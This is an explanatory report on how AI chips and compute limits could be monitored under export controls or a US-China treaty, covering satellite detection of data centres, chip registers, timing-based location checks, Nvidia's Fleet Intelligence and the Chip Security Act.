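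To stop leaks, inspectors would track new accelerators from the factory and halt production at any plant they could not monitor, as the draft treaty also proposes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to keep working under a lower limit, largely because so few companies can make the chips, although it would become easier to steal enough chips to matter. But SMIC makes Huawei's accelerators in China, so inspectors would also need Beijing's permission to enter SMIC's factories.

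Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first. As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, hidden sites become smaller and harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Inspectors would have to search only once, at the start of the agreement, if no new chips leaked, but otherwise they would have to keep searching. Yet the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare concentrate on monitoring known chips.

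These conclusions apply only to AI accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover CPUs or consumer graphics cards, so their paper gives no reason to think anyone could enforce a limit on home computers. They also don't cover politics, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### How small a site satellites can find

Data centres turn their electricity into heat, and their cooling equipment is often visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. It needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual.

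The table shows how this sign disappears in smaller sites. The last column assumes that the chips run at half their peak speed.

| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 4 months |

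The evidence that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 MW comes from a single analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. These results exclude false alarms, which would matter to inspectors searching a whole country. But intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than researchers who use public data.

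The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100e, which would draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. Satellites reliably find only clusters at least 625 times larger. They would be far more useful for enforcing a looser limit, such as the one in two of the eight proposals, which would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Finishing such a run in four months would take 100,000 H100e and about 100 MW, which satellites could reliably find unless the developer could spread the work over many smaller sites.

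Electricity records could also help find hidden data centres, which use a lot of power at a steady rate. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. Inspectors would also need the local power company's help. The United States could therefore not check a Chinese building's electricity records without Beijing's consent, though it could still photograph the building by satellite.

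All these estimates assume the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if the owner is, nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

### Chips without a known address

Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that hold about 3 million AI chips, or 15% of the world's 20.2 million. It looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Under a treaty, companies would also have to declare their data centres, which would bring most of the chips under monitoring.

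The number of chips whose owners are unknown is a better guide to what could stay hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to named companies, which leaves about 4.5 million. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China as a whole, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them, leaving about a million. If each was as fast as an H100, a million chips could fill 1,000 sites, each able to complete a forbidden training run in 12 days.

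Informants could reveal sites that satellites miss, because someone has to install the machines and keep them running. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports between 10% and 30% of the resulting fine, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a penalty like the $252 million that Applied Materials paid, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. But informants would get no reward for reporting shell companies that never pay their fines. A small site also employs fewer people who might report it.

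Chips can also leave traces online. In October 2026 the security company Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips, including 32 B300s, at Chinese internet addresses because the chips' owners had left monitoring software open to the public. Lava warned that the addresses do not prove where the hardware is, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*.

A finished AI model may reveal which type of chip its developers used. Before training, software fills the model with random-looking numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on the chip. The researcher Will Depue found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, according to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. For one DeepSeek model, he reproduced 445 rows of starting numbers exactly on a B300 but could not on an H100. His method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers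 had disclosed their hardware. This is good evidence of the type of chip but not of its location, since the companies could have rented Blackwells abroad. Inspectors could not use the method on a secret model unless they obtained a copy.

### Timing a chip's reply

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues, compares five ways to check where exported chips are. Inspectors can visit, ask the owner to mail in chips, or look at them over video. Companies can use inventory software, or the chips can help establish their own location. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a good method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and timed replies from the chips currently meet all four criteria.

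To time a reply, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds. If the signals travel through fibre, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would need at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre, which would raise the limit to only 750 kilometres.

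Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so most chips look further away than they are. A smuggler can add more delay but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore considers timing harder to fake than satellite positioning (GPS), though less precise. This imprecision matters most near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so even a chip that replied to a server in Hanoi within 2 milliseconds could be in China. Inspectors could narrow the area by using several servers.

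The server must also verify which chip is responding. The chip normally proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, but someone with physical access might be able to extract the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its own hardware characteristics instead. They achieved up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

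IAPS estimated that a timing scheme would cost less than $1 million. Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. They still recommend inspections as a supplement. Feldgoise said that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra checks would deter.

### What registers and inspections add

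A reply is useful only if officials know where the chip should be. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require companies to report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled AI chips. BIS could build a register from these reports and compare it with the replies.

A register also makes physical inspections more efficient, because inspectors can check a random sample of the chips. If a share m of the registered chips is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one gap is

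1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Megaspeed's sites appeared to hold 37% fewer chips than the company had imported. If 37% of chips were missing, ten random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance, and if 0.1% were missing, they would need about 3,000. In a fleet of a million H100s, 0.1% is 1,000 chips, which is enough to worry about under a strict treaty.

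The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose any chip on the list and go to see it, but Megaspeed did not always allow this. Nvidia refused further sales, but that does not recover the chips already sold.

### Diversion that timing would miss

| Situation | Result of a timing check |
|---|---|
| A smuggled chip is online in China and answers | The reply takes too long |
| A smuggled chip never connects to the server | No reply |
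| A chip is in a lorry or warehouse | No reply, though nothing may be wrong |
| A Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia | A normal reply |
| An older or foreign chip lacks the feature | No check is possible |

Smugglers would probably stop their chips from responding, so inspectors would have to investigate chips that don't respond as well as those that respond late. This would have helped in the Supermicro case, since the alleged non-working replicas could not have responded in place of the missing servers. But broken and unused chips don't respond either, and BIS has too few people to visit them all. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that response times reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored, when many diversions happen.

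OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported in 2025 that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments. These devices can follow a box that nobody has opened, but officials first have to suspect the shipment.

A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Telling the two apart would require customer records or a check on the work itself. This is a serious gap for a treaty, because a government could break a limit on training without moving any chips.

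### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, as an Nvidia official explained in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The company introduced the optional software, called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 for managing data centres. A small program on the customer's machines also reports their temperature, power use and condition to an online service.

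On 30 November 2026, after the Megaspeed scandal, Nvidia announced that it would make its optional Fleet Intelligence software mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. Customers would use it to prove to BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips from all makers worldwide.

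Fleet Intelligence's cryptographic check of a chip's integrity works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*. It does not work on the older H100s and H200s that the Houston ring smuggled. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

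The customer has to install the program, so a smuggler can leave it out. The requirement gives Nvidia a reason to stop supplying that customer, but not a way to disable the chips. Nvidia says the software can only monitor and cannot turn anything off, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Huang told the Senate in December that he now recognised that no company could stop smuggling alone.

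### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement for advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department would have to set up the checks, and manufacturers would have to report credible signs of diversion. The department would also study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

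The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it in the final version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks who said the text had changed little. As of early December Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

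Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that it forbids back doors. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes a clause in *The Chip Security Act* under which the law cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working in certain places. The clause is weaker than a ban, because it alone does not stop Nvidia from adding a kill switch voluntarily.

### Why China calls it a back door

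When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it said American AI experts had revealed that the company's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report of the accusation, which did not name the experts. American politicians had proposed location checks two months earlier, so the regulator may have mistaken a proposed feature for one that Nvidia's H20 chip already had.

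The August report of hidden trackers made the Chinese suspicion more plausible, though the trackers were in selected shipments and not in the chips' circuits. Xinhua, the state news agency, then described the American measures as the work of a "surveillance empire", according to Garattoni's *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência*.

Timing a chip's replies can help locate it without revealing anything about the customer's work or letting anyone control the chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects much more, including how busy the chips are, and a rival could use this to work out when a large training run had started. Nvidia is also subject to American law, and a later update could add functions that the first version lacked. A Chinese official would have reason to worry about installing the software in a sensitive data centre, even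 if Nvidia was telling the truth about the current version.

Supporters of joint control have made fears of kill switches harder to dismiss. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, including the draft by Scher and colleagues, list such switches among the ways to enforce a limit. If only Washington could use them, it could threaten to turn off Chinese data centres in a crisis.

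### Could one system serve both governments?

Timing checks would work equally well for both sides. China could put its own servers near each declared American data centre and measure the delays itself, so it would not have to trust American servers. The United States could do the same in China. But an export control system only has to show that American chips are outside China, while a joint system would also have to cover chips inside the United States and China, including Huawei's.

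Confirming which chip is responding is the harder problem. If Nvidia issues the keys that identify its chips, Beijing has to trust that Nvidia has not given copies to the American government, which could use them to make another machine impersonate a chip it had moved. Washington would have the same doubt about Huawei. Hardware fingerprints could reduce this dependence on the manufacturers if both governments recorded them when a chip left the factory, but someone would first have to show that the method works on millions of chips.

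If chip designs were open to inspection, each side could look for hidden functions instead of trusting the manufacturer. Nvidia has taken a small step toward this by publishing the code of the program that customers install. But inspectors can't tell from published code whether a particular machine is running it, or what else is in the chip. They would also have to take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design, which would be slow and would expose trade secrets.

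A simpler option would be to put the checking equipment outside the accelerator. The two governments could jointly design a small device that measured a server's power use or network traffic, and each could take samples apart to inspect them. The device would have far fewer parts than an AI chip, and neither Nvidia nor Huawei would have to reveal its designs. It might also work with older chips that have no security features. Koopmanschap and Barten think such external checks are promising but say it is unclear whether they could cover every case.

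An open design would answer the accusation of a back door, but it would not make China accept American export controls. In November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson called the controls "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. As long as location checks serve only those controls, China would be helping to enforce an embargo against itself by accepting them. Buyers in other countries may object as well, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that building American enforcement into chips could push them towards other suppliers. Huawei could then advertise that its chips have no American tracking. It would lose that advantage under a joint limit, because its chips would have to pass the same checks.
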